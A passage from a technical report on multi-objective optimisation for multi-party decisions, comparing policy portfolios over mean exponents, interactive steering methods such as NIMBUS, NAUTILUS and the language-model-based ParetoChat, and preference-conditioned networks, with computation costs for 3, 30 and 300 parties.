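| Taxi, 4 routes | 3 | 44 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| | 10 | 144 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Choosing the exponents carefully was worthwhile. In the disaster setting, five policies for random values of $p$ averaged 0.889, while five random policies averaged 0.627. The method that needs less computation seems preferable unless the last few per cent matter.

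These experiments give little evidence about computing time, because in all three settings the "program" picked the best policy from a finite list that Kim and colleagues had already trained. In a new world model, each of the 62 programs for disaster aid could take as long as computing the Nash policy. However, Kim and colleagues proved that the best policy for one exponent is nearly the best for a nearby exponent, so a planner can start each program from the previous one's solution. The guarantee also assumes exact optimisation. One taxi portfolio with a target of 0.9 reached only 0.87, probably because the learning algorithm missed the best policies.

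Portfolios stay small only because the family is narrow. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) studies costs instead of gains. It proves that, for any family that moves steadily from the total cost to the largest single cost, the number of solutions needed to come within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best is at most proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon$. For the family of all weighted sums, its bound grows exponentially with $n$, which it proves is unavoidable without further assumptions. A mean has one setting, $p$, and treats all parties alike, while a weighted sum has $n-1$ independent settings and can favour any party. So a portfolio for the means won't show party 2 what it would get if its utility counted double, and may not include P2.

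They apply their method to deciding where to subsidise pharmacies in parts of the United States that have lost them. In Mississippi, mostly Black areas make up 35 per cent of the areas they mapped but 61 per cent of those with poor access. A planner with a portfolio can compare proposed locations on a map, and these are easier to discuss in public than a choice of exponent.

### Steering from one policy to the next

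Interactive methods show people one policy, collect their reactions and compute another. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024) gives a typical instruction, which is to improve the first objective without worsening the second and accept a drop in the third. Each instruction becomes an optimisation problem. Suppose that, starting from the Nash point, party 1 would accept a utility as low as 4.5 and party 2 as low as 3, and they want to know how this would affect party 3. Maximising $u_3$ under those two minimums gives $(4.5, 3, 1.75)$.

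*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes the main varieties. In a reference-point method, people name the level they hope to reach on each objective, and the software finds efficient solutions near those levels. The version Ceyhan tested returns up to $n+1$ solutions per round for $n$ objectives. With NIMBUS, people sort the objectives into those they want to improve, improve up to a stated level, keep as they are, allow to worsen, or let change freely. It returns at most four solutions per round, however many objectives there are.

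ParetoChat uses a language model to translate ordinary requests into programs. In one conversation about food deliveries, a user asks for a balance between cost and speed and gets a plan that costs €9,000, with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asks for something close to 30 minutes and gets a plan that costs €25,000 and averages 34 minutes. Finding this too expensive, the user asks for something in between and gets one that costs €14,000 and averages 35 minutes. The user learns how much faster delivery costs by comparing these plans, without having to state a weight.

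Ceyhan tested ParetoChat on standard problems with two to four objectives, using a second language model to simulate the customer. The simulated customer could rate a solution only after being shown it. ParetoChat needed fewer solutions than the older methods, but the quality of its final choice varied more. In a trial with real delivery data, it sometimes translated a request into the wrong settings, so Ceyhan wants users to be able to see and correct them. It can also return an inefficient solution, because a request for something "in between" limits how good each objective may be.

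All this assumes one person who knows what they want, or is finding out. *Abstracts of Journal Articles of Kaisa Miettinen* summarises a 2025 review of methods for groups, which notes that most research has concentrated on a single decision-maker. It also describes a project in which two people agreed on a steel composition judged by six objectives. But they were designing a common product, which is much easier than bargaining over who gets what.

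Steering is difficult for opposed parties because every move from one efficient policy to another makes somebody worse off, and that party has a reason to object. The NAUTILUS methods avoid this by starting from a poor outcome and improving every objective in each round, so nobody has to give anything up until the search reaches the frontier. In the running example, the parties could start at $(0,0,0)$ with the system off. NAUTILI is a version for groups, but the DESDEO manual *How to use the NAUTILI method* warns that the whole group has to wait for the computations in each round. It suggests approximating the frontier first to speed this up, which would bring back the computation that the designers wanted to avoid. The final outcome also depends on how the software combines the directions that different parties ask for, which is itself a rule for compromise.

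### One network for every set of weights

If the designers train one neural network that takes the parties' weights as an input, anyone can change those weights and see the result almost immediately.

With ordinary weighted sums, the result tends to jump. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, show this in a model with four states and two actions, where 100 settings of the weights reached only the corners of the frontier. They instead maximise

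$$-\tau \ln \sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(I_i - u_i)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $I_i$ is at least the most party $i$ could get and $\tau$ is a small positive number. This is a smoothed way of minimising the largest weighted shortfall. Without the smoothing, and with $I_i$ equal to party $i$'s ideal and $w_i$ to 1 divided by its ideal gain, it would be the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

For finite world models, Kubo and colleagues proved that every set of positive weights then selects exactly one efficient vector of utilities, and that every efficient vector has a set of weights that selects it. They also proved that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the utilities, as long as no weight is close to zero. The proof covers exact computation, not neural networks. On eight standard tasks, their network ranked 1.75 on average among six methods for how much of the achievable set its policies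 covered, while weighted sums ranked 4.25. The ranks were much closer for the average benefit to users with different preferences, at 3.12 and 3.88.

Whether quality drops as the number of parties grows depends on the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained their own network on the simulated city described earlier. They measured how many of its policies were efficient relative to one another, and how reliably an objective improved when its weight rose. The second measure, the ordering score, is 1 if the objective always improves and about 0.5 if the weight makes no difference.

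| Problem | Objectives | Policies not dominated by another | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| More demands | 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sparse rewards, first version | 5 | 38% | 0.93 |
| Sparse rewards, second version | 5 | 26% | 0.83 |
| Varied dependencies, first version | 5 | 30% | 0.86 |
| Varied dependencies, second version | 5 | 95% | 0.94 |

The problems with five objectives were also harder in other ways, so we can't tell from the table how much of the decline comes from the number of objectives. In a more controlled test, Jiang and colleagues kept the objectives simple and raised their number from 5 to 20. Performance stayed fairly stable, and the ordering score with 20 objectives was still 0.89. But each objective depended on its own product and always rose with output, which is about the easiest kind of conflict over resources. The true frontier was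 also too large to compute, so they checked only whether the network used all the available resources.

A network that covers more of the frontier may follow the weights less closely. In a city with 100 demands, a network designed for graphs covered about four times the volume of a plain one, but its ordering score was 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the plain network. Someone who raises their own weight and sees their utility fall will not trust the display. The designers could use such a network only for exploration, then compute the chosen policy exactly and send the result to the verifier.

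### Three, 30 and 300 parties

The table counts programs for each option, apart from the network, which takes one training run whatever the number of parties.

| Option | 3 parties | 30 parties | 300 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four rules, including the ideal point | 7 | 34 | 304 |
| Cost of an extra unit for each party, shared among the rest | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Cost of an extra unit for every ordered pair | 6 | 870 | 89,700 |
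| Portfolio of five policies, cheaper method | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten rounds of NIMBUS | up to 40 | up to 40 | up to 40 |
| Ten rounds of the reference-point method | up to 40 | up to 310 | up to 3,010 |

With three parties, the designers may as well try to map the frontier. Forejt and colleagues needed only about 60 solves for three objectives, and the designers can use the map to answer every question in the table.

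With 30 parties, mapping the Pareto frontier is usually infeasible unless the parties share a few underlying concerns. Computing the four rules, a portfolio of five policies and, for each party, the shared loss from giving it an extra unit takes 69 programs in total. Covering all 870 ordered pairs of parties would take only 2.3 hours at 9.5 seconds each.

With 300 parties, computing all the pairs would take about ten days on one computer, and nobody would read all 89,700 answers. The designers could publish the four rules, the ideal point and a portfolio, and answer other questions as they come up. Steering doesn't suit a group this large because 300 people would have to agree on each instruction, even though NIMBUS takes no more programs than before. Representatives could steer instead, but the other parties would then depend on them to ask the right questions.

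Some losses remain at any size. Like a published frontier, these options don't cover objectives that nobody included, and their results go out of date when the designers correct the world model. The parties also still depend on whoever runs the computations to answer new questions.
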